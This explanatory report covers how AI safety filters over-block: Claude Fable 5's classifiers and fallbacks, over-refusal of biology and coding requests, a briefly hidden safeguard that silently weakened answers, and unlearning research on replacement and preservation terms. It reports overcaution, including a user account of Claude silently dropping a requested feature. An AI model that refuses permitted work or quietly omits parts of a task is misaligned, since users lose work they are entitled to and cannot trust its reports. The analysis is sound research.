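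The pause was much broader than either fault. It stopped the inaccurate pictures of soldiers, but also every picture of a nurse or a football crowd. The gorilla block in Google Photos had similarly stopped correct labels along with the racist mistakes. But Google began restoring Gemini's feature about six months later with a new image model, whereas the gorilla block was still in place after eight years.

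### Claude Fable 5 at launch

The fullest recent record concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use, but with extra safety classifiers. When one of these flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers as a fallback and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, flagged requests from software developers who connect to the model directly are blocked by default and returned with a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

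Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. They triggered far more often in biology, because the company routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. As one example, it cited a test in which its newest models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shells of viruses used in gene therapy. Anthropic feared that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

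Users complained at once. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who reported that the word "cancer" triggered the biology filter. Other users filed bug reports about a blocked request to edit a security architect's résumé and about laboratory management software. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

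Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates gene activity from RNA sequencing data, and wanted help rewriting it in another programming language. Earlier Opus models had helped with several similar rewrites. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes sending Fable a long plan with instructions for implementation and testing. The safeguards immediately flagged it and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. The task was software engineering, one of Fable's main strengths, but the classifier had apparently reacted to the software's biological subject rather than to what Patro wanted done.

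### The safety margin

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much.

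The new classifier targeted a behaviour that had alarmed the government, but Anthropic considered it routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. So the company accepted more blocks on ordinary programming to stop something it thought carried little risk.

According to the same announcement, Anthropic's classifiers block ambiguous requests as well as harmful ones, with a further safety margin on top, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

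Anthropic's main justification for the wide margin is that it allowed an earlier general release. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and says that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed it by weeks or months. Anthropic also argues that wrongly allowing harmful queries could be catastrophic, and that harmless and harmful biology can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against.

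This argument is stronger than the complaints suggest. If Anthropic had held Fable back, a biologist would have had to use Opus 4.8 anyway, and programmers would have had nothing new. The broad filter interrupted biologists and wasted their effort, but it left them with little less ability than they had with the previous product. Collateral damage is usually measured against the underlying model, though, and by that measure biologists lost nearly everything the new model could add in their field. The argument also assumes that no narrower filter would have been safe enough in June, which outsiders can't check.

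### The August and September updates

The replacement took about eight weeks. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or school biology.

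In the threshold model described earlier, a company can reduce blocks by moving the threshold or by telling harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately. Anthropic says it did both, moving the boundary and making the classifier better at subtle distinctions. The 85 percent figure can't show how much each change contributed without the share of dangerous requests caught before and after. The announcement says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends).

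Anthropic still routed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task while the company was tuning the filter.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Its changes cut false positives in cybersecurity by 60 percent, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’*. Digital Pakistan gives the figure as 60 percent fewer false positives per session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 compares its safeguards with those of Fable 5 at launch, and adds that the new safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

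The system card also says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. The definition of a false positive may explain how the margin could widen while false positives fell. The card defines one as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block", but in August the company had applied the term to very low-risk requests inside the safety margin, which it blocks on purpose. If the 60 percent figure follows the card's definition, it leaves out every harmless request in the margin. A company using that definition could reduce its false positives just by deciding to block more. There's no sign that Anthropic did so, and Fable 5.1 permits some work that Fable 5 blocked, such as looking for vulnerabilities in source code. But the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

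### One question for several models

Biologists kept complaining after these updates, about Fable and other models. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick compared Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 with four leading models whose weights anyone can download. Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote a single research question about saponin, a soap-like substance that laboratories use to break open human cells in a patient's sample so that the DNA of any microbes is easier to find. The models had to explain how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in salty conditions.

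Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, as did the open models in all seven of their runs. Quick graded the answers at 75 percent for Opus 5 and between 60 and 85 percent for the open models.

This is a clear example of over-refusal, but it is very weak evidence of how common the problem is. One refusal in one attempt is compatible with a true refusal rate from about 3 to 100 percent, and that range covers only repeated attempts at the same question. The grades are just as uncertain. DeepSeek's model scored 60 percent at one effort setting and 85 percent at another, a bigger gap than the one between Opus 5 and the best open models. The person who wrote the question also graded the answers.

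Constantinides and Quick also report that Claude's sensitivity changed from week to week, even within the same release. In one week, they say, Opus refused to explain *k*-mer, a basic term in the field for a stretch of DNA of a fixed length, but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. If such changes are typical, even a much larger test would need to be repeated over time.

### A safeguard that users could not see

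Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which gave users no notice. It applied to what Anthropic calls frontier LLM development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train the largest language models. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the safeguard would make Fable's own answer less effective rather than send the request to another model. It would do this, for example, by altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction or applying small add-ons to its weights.

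This prohibition was enforced by deliberately degrading the output. A test that counts refusals would have missed it because the model still answered. Users could not tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. About 30 percent of their requests would have been affected if they accounted for 0.1 percent of all traffic, or about 3 percent if they were heavy users and accounted for 1 percent.

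The system card says Anthropic imposed the restriction because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most likely to ignore them. According to a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company could release an invisible one sooner and target it more narrowly, with very few false positives.

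Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. He argued that this would concentrate power without slowing AI down. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, worried about the effect on people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a wider worry that the restrictions would hinder academic research.

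Some commentators accepted the restrictions but objected to hiding one of them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* considered the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and the hidden filter damaging. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* defended Anthropic's right to stop others from using the model to build frontier systems, even if part of the motive was commercial, but called hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

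Anthropic reversed the decision within two days, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The restriction itself stayed, and the company told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Blocking more harmless requests seems acceptable in exchange for openness, because users who see a fallback can rephrase the request or use another model, whereas they may build on an answer if they don't know it was weakened.

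In November 2026, after the policy had ended, users again accused Claude of sabotaging AI research, as Pearl (2026) reported in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied that the company weakens answers about AI research when it serves the model. But he said that it had limited some AI research skills during the training of Fable 5.2, including "kernel work" (writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips), so that the model was about as capable in those areas as Opus 5.5. Such a limit is built into the model's weights and triggers no notice. Similar changes damaged neighbouring abilities in the unlearning experiments, but Wee Arbus gave no figures on whether this one did.

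He attributed some of the other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. For example, the founder of a dating service wrote that Claude had agreed to add a filter by race, then removed it without saying so. These are individual accounts, and some users thought the filter was a bad idea. If the founder's account is accurate, the model left out the filter silently instead of refusing to add it, and a user is much less likely to notice an omission than a refusal.

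### Refusal rates in production traffic

Anthropic has published more precise figures for an older and narrower set of filters, its constitutional classifiers, which block requests that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that adding them to a Claude model raised refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Their successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), had a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on production traffic.

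The 0.05 percent is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or biology. It corresponds to 500 refusals per million requests, and most of those could still be mistakes because harmful requests are so rare. The mistakes would also affect a small group of people. If 1 percent of requests were about biology and all the refusals came from these, 5 percent of biology requests would be refused. The figure also doesn't cover Fable 5's biology filter, which Anthropic built to be much broader, or the hidden safeguard, whose estimated share was 0.03 percent.

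System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, also report how often a model refuses harmless requests. Anthropic found "very low rates of over-refusal" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on topics covered by its usage policy. The card for Fable 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but the test used Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards. The result is therefore little evidence of what Fable's users experience when a separate classifier intercepts their request, since the classifier can block questions that the model would have answered. *RefusalBench* ran into the same problem when it tested Anthropic's models.

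### What the company figures count

| Published figure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% (Fable 5, June) | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | The share among biology sessions |
| 85% fewer (biology, August) | Fallbacks in Anthropic's testing | The starting number, and how many were harmless |
| 60% fewer (cybersecurity, September) | False positives, reportedly per session | The starting number and a fixed definition |
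| 0.03% (hidden safeguard) | Estimated share of traffic affected | The share within the affected organisations |
| 0.38 points (2025 classifiers) | Rise in refusals on user traffic | Which users and subjects it affected |
| 0.05% (2026 classifiers) | Production traffic refused | How many of the refusals were mistakes |

An average over all sessions hides problems for a small group of users. If 1 session in 50 involved biology and the safeguards triggered in every one, biology would add only 2 percentage points to the overall rate. Anthropic could truthfully report an overall rate below 5 percent even if biologists found the model useless.

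An 85 percent drop in fallbacks also doesn't show how much the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks, has changed. Suppose a test produced 1,000 biology fallbacks before the August update and 150 after it. If 900 of the original 1,000 requests were harmless and 100 were dual-use, the new classifier could still block every dual-use request while cutting harmless blocks from 900 to 50, a large improvement in accuracy. If only 700 were harmless and 300 were dual-use, at least 150 dual-use requests would now get through, so part of the drop would come from a looser rule.

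Even 50 harmless blocks can't be turned into a rate without the total number of harmless biology requests. Anthropic's statement about the launch allows a rough guess at the rate for all biology queries. If almost all of them fell back in June, and the 85 percent drop is measured against that level, around 15 percent still fell back in August. Some of these would be the virology and toxicology requests that the company intends to block.

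Figures from live traffic also leave out people who have stopped asking. If half of the biologists on a service take their questions elsewhere, biology fallbacks drop by about half even if the filter hasn't changed. Some users are doing this. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers in fields that Anthropic considers risky to have a backup model, and Pietro Schirano, one of the November critics in Pearl's article, built a tool that sends research work from Claude to rival models. Testing each version of a classifier on the same set of requests avoids part of this problem, and the 85 percent figure may come from such a test. But test requests collected from recent traffic will under-represent people who left because of the earlier filter.

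## Experiments that change what replaces the forbidden output

When a classifier flags a question to Claude Fable 5, the user gets an answer from an older model. Anthropic could instead have shown an error message, a partial answer or, as it briefly did for AI research, a weakened answer with no notice. Researchers who edit a model's weights to block an output must also choose what replaces it. In their case, the choice also affects requests that nobody meant to block, because training the model to produce the replacement changes weights that other concepts depend on.

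### Choosing another picture

Many erasure methods train an image model to respond to the forbidden word as if it were another prompt, often an empty one. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested whether a better replacement would do less damage. They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of every concept and counted those for which the concept was among an image classifier's top five predictions.

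With the empty prompt as the replacement, erasing "English springer" also damaged the other dog breeds but left most of the other groups intact. Erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. The oboe and the bell cote, a small shelter for church bells, suffered whatever the researchers erased, even Taylor Swift. The original model had drawn these two recognisably in only about 60 to 80 percent of pictures. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector. An ability that is already unreliable may therefore be at risk from any edit, even one that targets an unrelated concept.

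The researchers then erased one concept from each group with seven replacements. A synonym did the least damage, but the model kept drawing the forbidden concept. Two unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A broader category, such as "dog" for "English springer", still harmed related concepts and sometimes erased less completely. In all five groups, the replacement that did the least damage while still erasing the concept was a close relative, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

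The scoring may overstate how well closely related concepts are preserved. Bui and colleagues picked each group's members partly because the classifier tended to confuse them. If an edited model drew a Clumber spaniel when asked for an English setter, the classifier might still list "English setter" among its five guesses, and the setter would then count as preserved.

Their own method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for the replacement during training. Leaving out the noise level and the unfinished picture, its objective is

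min_θ max_r ‖ε_θ(c) − ε_θ*(r)‖² + λ‖ε_θ(r) − ε_θ*(r)‖²

Here c is the forbidden concept, r is the replacement, θ* is the original weights and θ is the edited weights. Training adjusts θ to make both terms small, so that the model responds to c as it used to respond to r, and its response to r stays the same. Meanwhile, the search looks for the r that makes the terms large. It avoids synonyms of c, because they make the first term small, and favours concepts that the edit is disturbing, which are usually close to c. In practice, r is a weighted mixture of words from the 100 closest to c.

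The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten easily recognised objects. The researchers erased five at a time and checked the other five. AC, one of the methods compared in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, also uses a replacement. AP is an earlier method from the same group as AGE.

| Model | Erased object not recognised | Preserved object recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4% | 97.6% | 16.1 |
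| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% | 17.9 |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% | 19.1 |
| AC | 96.8% | 66.5% | 16.6 |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% | 16.9 |
| AP | 96.1% | 79.9% | 16.3 |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% | 16.1 |

AGE erased slightly less than most of the others and preserved far more. But the ten objects include a parachute, a golf ball and a French horn, so few of the preserved objects were neighbours of the erased ones. In a harder test, the researchers erased all 25 of their original concepts at once and checked 75 others, a third of them similar to the erased ones. When AGE searched a list of common English words, it removed about as much as ESD (80.2 against 78.3 percent) and preserved only slightly more (73.9 against 72.1 percent). When it searched a list of ImageNet categories, it preserved 91.8 percent but removed only 65.6 percent. Much of its advantage in preservation in this test therefore came from erasing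 less.

The word list also had a large effect in the smaller test. When ChatGPT supplied objects resembling each forbidden one, AGE preserved 96.5 percent of the permitted objects, but the classifier still found the erased objects in 58.2 percent of pictures. For "church", the search had selected replacements such as "chapel" and "shrine".

### Sibling concepts

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison on ten concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, changing only the type of replacement and keeping the erasure algorithm and its settings fixed. One type was a sibling, which belongs to the same category as the forbidden concept but lacks its defining features. The table shows how far a score for each concept's presence fell, not the share of pictures without the concept.

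| Replacement | Example for "cat" | Fall for the erased concept | Fall for its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | Kitten | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Lookalike | Tiger | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| Broad or empty | Animal, or no prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| Sibling | Raccoon | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| Unrelated | Chair | 25.3% | 4.5% |

Sibling concepts removed more of the forbidden concept than broad or empty replacements did, and they damaged its neighbours less. They did half as much damage as unrelated concepts but also removed less. For each point of removal, neighbours lost about 0.15 points with siblings and 0.18 with unrelated concepts, a modest advantage for siblings.

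The full SELECT method has a language model propose siblings of the forbidden concept, then ranks them with two automatic tests. The first checks that a candidate doesn't share the forbidden concept's associations, such as "red" and "stain" for "blood". The second checks that it fits naturally into prompts written for the forbidden concept. The best candidate becomes the replacement, and the next best join the retain set. Across nine objects, SELECT reduced recognition of the erased object to 0.5 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for a fixed general replacement, while recognition of neighbours was about the same (92.5 against 91.6 percent). SELECT also changed the retain set, so the improvement can't be attributed to the replacement alone.

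A test on 200 celebrities is more informative because both versions protected the same 100 people. Sibling replacements improved removal but not preservation. They cut recognition of the erased celebrities from 24.2 to 12.7 percent with one erasure method and from 2.5 to 1.6 percent with MACE. Recognition of the protected celebrities fell slightly, from 89.3 to 88.7 percent with the first method and from 79.0 to 76.9 percent with MACE.

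A close replacement can also defeat the purpose of a prohibition. SELECT replaced Spider-Man with Batman, which would be little help to a developer worried about copyright, because Batman is copyrighted too.

### Moving forbidden text towards permitted text

In language models, RMU pushes the internal activations for hazardous text towards a random direction, and harmless questions that mention the subject can get pushed along with it. RA², the method by Ling and colleagues, uses activations from permitted text as the destination instead. It works in four steps:

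1. The program runs ordinary Wikipedia text through the model and records the activations at one layer. It keeps 5,000 that are spread widely apart, called anchors.
2. For each token of hazardous text, it finds the three anchors that point in the most similar directions and gives the closest one the most weight.
3. Training turns the hazardous activations towards those anchors, while a preservation term at the next layer holds the activations for permitted text where they were.
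4. The program keeps updating the anchors from permitted text as the model changes.

The loss is

L(θ) = λ_a · average of Σ_j α_j[1 − cos(h_θ(x_f), r_j)] + λ_r · average of ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_0(x_r)‖²

Here r_j is an anchor, α_j is its weight, and the other symbols mean the same as in RMU's loss. The two terms act on neighbouring layers. Each weight is proportional to exp(−d_j/τ), where d_j = 1 − cos is a distance and τ controls how strongly the nearest anchor dominates. If the three cosines are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and τ is 0.1, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the token's term in the first average is 0.24. That term would be zero if the activation pointed in the same direction as all its anchors.

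The table gives accuracy in percent for Zephyr-7B.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| RA² | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| RA² with 16 nearest anchors instead of 3 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 37.7 |
| RA² with the direction reversed | 29.5 | 57.1 | 24.0 |

RMU, with about the same forgetting and the same MMLU score, scored only 29.4 percent in the last column. The reversed version is stronger evidence that the target matters. It pushed hazardous activations away from the anchors, forgot just as much and did slightly better on the ordinary exam, but scored no better than guessing after a hazardous question. Spreading the target over 16 anchors also lowered the score by about 5 points, so a nearby target worked better than a vaguer one, much as it did for images.

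RA² still lost about 13 points compared with the original model. Its advantage is also less clear on the newer Qwen3-8B, where it scored 50.6 percent after a hazardous question and RMU scored 44.5 percent. But RA² had kept more general ability to begin with, and adding the hazardous question lowered its score by 16.0 points, compared with 12.8 for RMU.

### Safe completions

A chatbot trained to refuse has to classify each request as acceptable or not. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this classification can change with the wording of the request. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a request for technical details about setting off pyrotechnics when it read like an engineering problem, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same details.

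OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational details, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe partial answer with h = 0.6 earns 0.6. Refusing everything is therefore a poor strategy under this objective. The product does leave some room for small violations, because an answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 earns 0.72, more than the safe partial answer.

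OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained on safe completions and the other trained to refuse, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers to ambiguous requests, and the two were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than the other model's.

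Its safe answers were also more helpful. The gain was slight on harmless and ambiguous requests, but more than 1 point on a 4-point scale on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious requests comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, still found the new model's answers more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. They rated 90 percent of its answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model.

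The difference in severity was largest between OpenAI's products. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the training method than the controlled one.

### Newer tests of partial answers

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) question whether leaving out details makes an answer safe. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4. The table shows the results for ambiguous requests, averaged over the models.

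| Kind of answer | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original request | 58.1% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 18.7% |

High-level answers can still reveal weak points or strategies. The table doesn't prove that they are worse than direct answers, because the models chose how to answer and may have kept to high-level answers for the riskiest requests. For the same reason, answering a safer version of the request may look better partly because the models did so when requests were easier. The safer version resembles a sibling concept, since the user gets something specific, permitted and close to what they asked for.

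The wording of a request also still affected whether the answers were safe. When the researchers phrased each ambiguous request in five ways, the models answered all five versions safely for only 53 percent of requests and gave a mixture of safe and unsafe answers for 25 percent. Misjudging the request didn't cause every unsafe answer. When GPT-5.4 was shown only a request that it had answered unsafely and asked how to handle it, it often recommended a limited answer or a refusal.

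These results depend on one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On ambiguous requests, its harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a typical human rater. GPT-5.4 also wrote the requests used to test it.

Safe completions appear rare when a request includes a picture. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the GPT-5 family gave them most often, in an average of 7.9 percent of cases.

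A developer can also change the form of a refusal without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adds two directions to a model's activations as it generates text, one associated with refusing and the other with explaining and suggesting alternatives. The refusal direction starts strong and fades, while the other grows. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the refusal direction is at half its starting strength and the other is at one and a half times its starting strength. The researchers report more constructive refusals from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with little loss on harmless requests.

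### What the user loses and whether the user can tell

| Replacement | What the user loses | Whether the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | The whole answer | Yes, but perhaps not the reason |
| Partial answer that states its limits | The withheld details | Yes |
| Partial answer that doesn't | The withheld details | Only by noticing the gap |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Whatever the stronger model would have added | Yes, if the product shows a notice |
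| Silent degradation | An unknown amount of accuracy or detail | Rarely |
| Picture of a related thing | The thing requested | Usually, unless the two look alike |

For harmless requests, a visible fallback is usually better for the user than a refusal, provided that the weaker model can do the task. Silent degradation can be worse than a refusal, because the user may rely on the weakened answer. These judgements are based on how each replacement works. No experiment described here compares all of them on the same requests, and few change only the replacement. The main ones that do are SELECT's comparisons of replacement types and celebrities, the reversed version of RA², and OpenAI's controlled pair of models. None of these measured what happened to users afterwards.

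The best evidence on users' reactions comes from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 480 people rated five kinds of reply to the same questions. They preferred full answers, followed by partial answers, which caused less than half as much dissatisfaction as bare refusals. But the researchers defined a partial answer as one that seems cooperative while being deliberately vague and never says it is withholding anything. Participants also played assigned roles and rated each reply immediately. They never had to act on a vague answer, so the study couldn't measure the harm of mistaking one for a complete answer.

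## Experiments that change what is preserved

The replacement determines what a model does with a forbidden request, and the preservation term is meant to protect everything else. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) defines the retain set as all the training data outside the forget set, but for a large model that is far too much to train on again. The four retain sets listed in *CURaTE* (2026) contain between 150 and 3,800 examples. Most of a large model's abilities therefore appear in no retain set, and whether they survive depends on what the preservation term holds fixed.

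### What each term holds fixed

The simplest term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. For a language model, this is

average of −log p_θ(y | x)

where x is a retained prompt and y is its answer. The term keeps the listed answers likely, but it doesn't restrict how the model divides the remaining probability among other words. A stricter term penalises any divergence from the original model's output, where θ* stands for the original weights:

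average of KL(p_θ*(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))

Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible next words, and the first word is correct. If unlearning swaps the other two probabilities, the ordinary loss doesn't change, but the divergence rises from 0 to about 0.22.

For image models, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give the usual equivalent, which compares the two models' noise estimates for a retained caption c_r:

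‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c_r) − ε_θ*(x_t, t, c_r)‖²

RMU and RA² instead match internal activations at one layer, with the penalty ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_0(x_r)‖². If the later layers don't change, keeping these activations fixed also keeps the output fixed, but only for the retained text.

UCE needs no training. It edits the matrices W that turn the embedding of each word (the list of numbers from the text encoder) into the signals that the cross-attention layers use. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, write its objective as

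min_Δ ‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC_*‖² + ‖(W + Δ)C₀ − WC₀‖²

The columns of C₁ are the embeddings of the forbidden concepts, those of C_* are their replacements, and those of C₀ are the concepts on the preserved list. The first term makes each forbidden concept produce the signal of its replacement, and the second penalises changes to the listed concepts. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step, provided that the inverse exists:

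W + Δ = W(C_*C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)(C₁C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)⁻¹

A concept that is in none of C₁, C_* and C₀ has no influence on this result.

Projection methods replace UCE's penalty with a firm constraint. They allow only edits with ΔC₀ = 0, so listed concepts produce exactly the same signals as before. The constraint can do more harm to unlisted concepts, however. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the developer looks for the smallest edit that changes the erased concept's signal by one unit.

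| Concept | Embedding | Change with no list | Change with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Listed | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Unlisted, similar to the listed one | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Unlisted, unlike the listed one | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 1.20 |

The list protects the listed concept completely and a similar one partly. But the edit can now act only in the remaining direction, so it must be larger there, and the last concept changes more than it would have without a list. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which gives the edit more ways to avoid changing such a concept.

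AEGIS uses no retain data. Its preservation term, ½‖θ − θ*‖², penalises the weights for moving away from their original values. Li, Li and colleagues argue that a small retain set can't represent everything the original model learned, and that results depend heavily on which examples the developer picks. Keeping the weights close to their original values limits the damage to all abilities, including those a retain set would miss. But the term penalises movement equally in every direction in weight space, so it gives no extra protection to the neighbouring concepts whose gradients overlap most with the erasure.

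Adversarial preservation builds its list during training. At each step a program searches a set of candidate concepts for the one that the edit is disturbing most, and the training then tries to restore it:

max_r ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, r) − ε_θ*(x_t, t, r)‖²

AGE's search for a replacement developed from this idea. It still draws candidates from a word list, but the developer doesn't have to guess in advance which ones are at risk.

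### Listed and unlisted neighbours

Benitez Pereira and colleagues ran a small experiment that varied only the retain set. They used SPARE to erase "football field" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 three times: with their default retain set, with one containing only sports scenes, and with one containing no sports scenes. They measured how much the CLIP score changed for ten scenes.

| Scenes | Default set | Sports scenes only | No sports scenes |
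|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (erased) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
| Four basketball and tennis courts, average | −9.7 | −0.5 | −15.4 |
| Five unrelated scenes, average | +0.2 | −1.1 | −0.3 |

When the retain set had no sports scenes, the courts' scores fell slightly more than the football field's own. Adding sports scenes prevented almost all of the courts' loss, and the football field's score still fell just as far, so protecting its neighbours did not weaken the removal. Scores for the five unrelated scenes, which included a rainforest and an abbey, changed little in any version, although all five were slightly lower when the retain set contained only sports scenes.

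The experiment tested only one erasure with one method. The protected courts were also in the retain set, so the results don't show whether listing basketball and tennis courts would preserve a volleyball court.

Xu and colleagues report results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without a preservation term on RWKU, a benchmark for removing real-world knowledge from language models. Both scores below measure how much of the correct answer the model reproduces. The first should be low and the second high.

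| Method | Forbidden facts | Neighbouring facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary retain loss | 68.8 | 81.4 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 66.1 | 75.5 | 63.4 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| NPO with ordinary retain loss | 33.9 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| NPO with KL term | 34.3 | 73.7 | 63.3 |

NPO alone lowered the model's score on neighbouring facts by 15.5 points. The preservation terms recovered only 1.3 and 1.6 of those points, and forgetting became slightly weaker. On MMLU, NPO alone lowered the score by only half a point, and the terms recovered nearly all of it. Gradient ascent with the KL term scored lower on neighbouring facts than gradient ascent alone, but produced slightly more forgetting. A larger weight on these terms might have preserved more, but would probably have weakened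 forgetting further.

### Testing on the same kind of prompt

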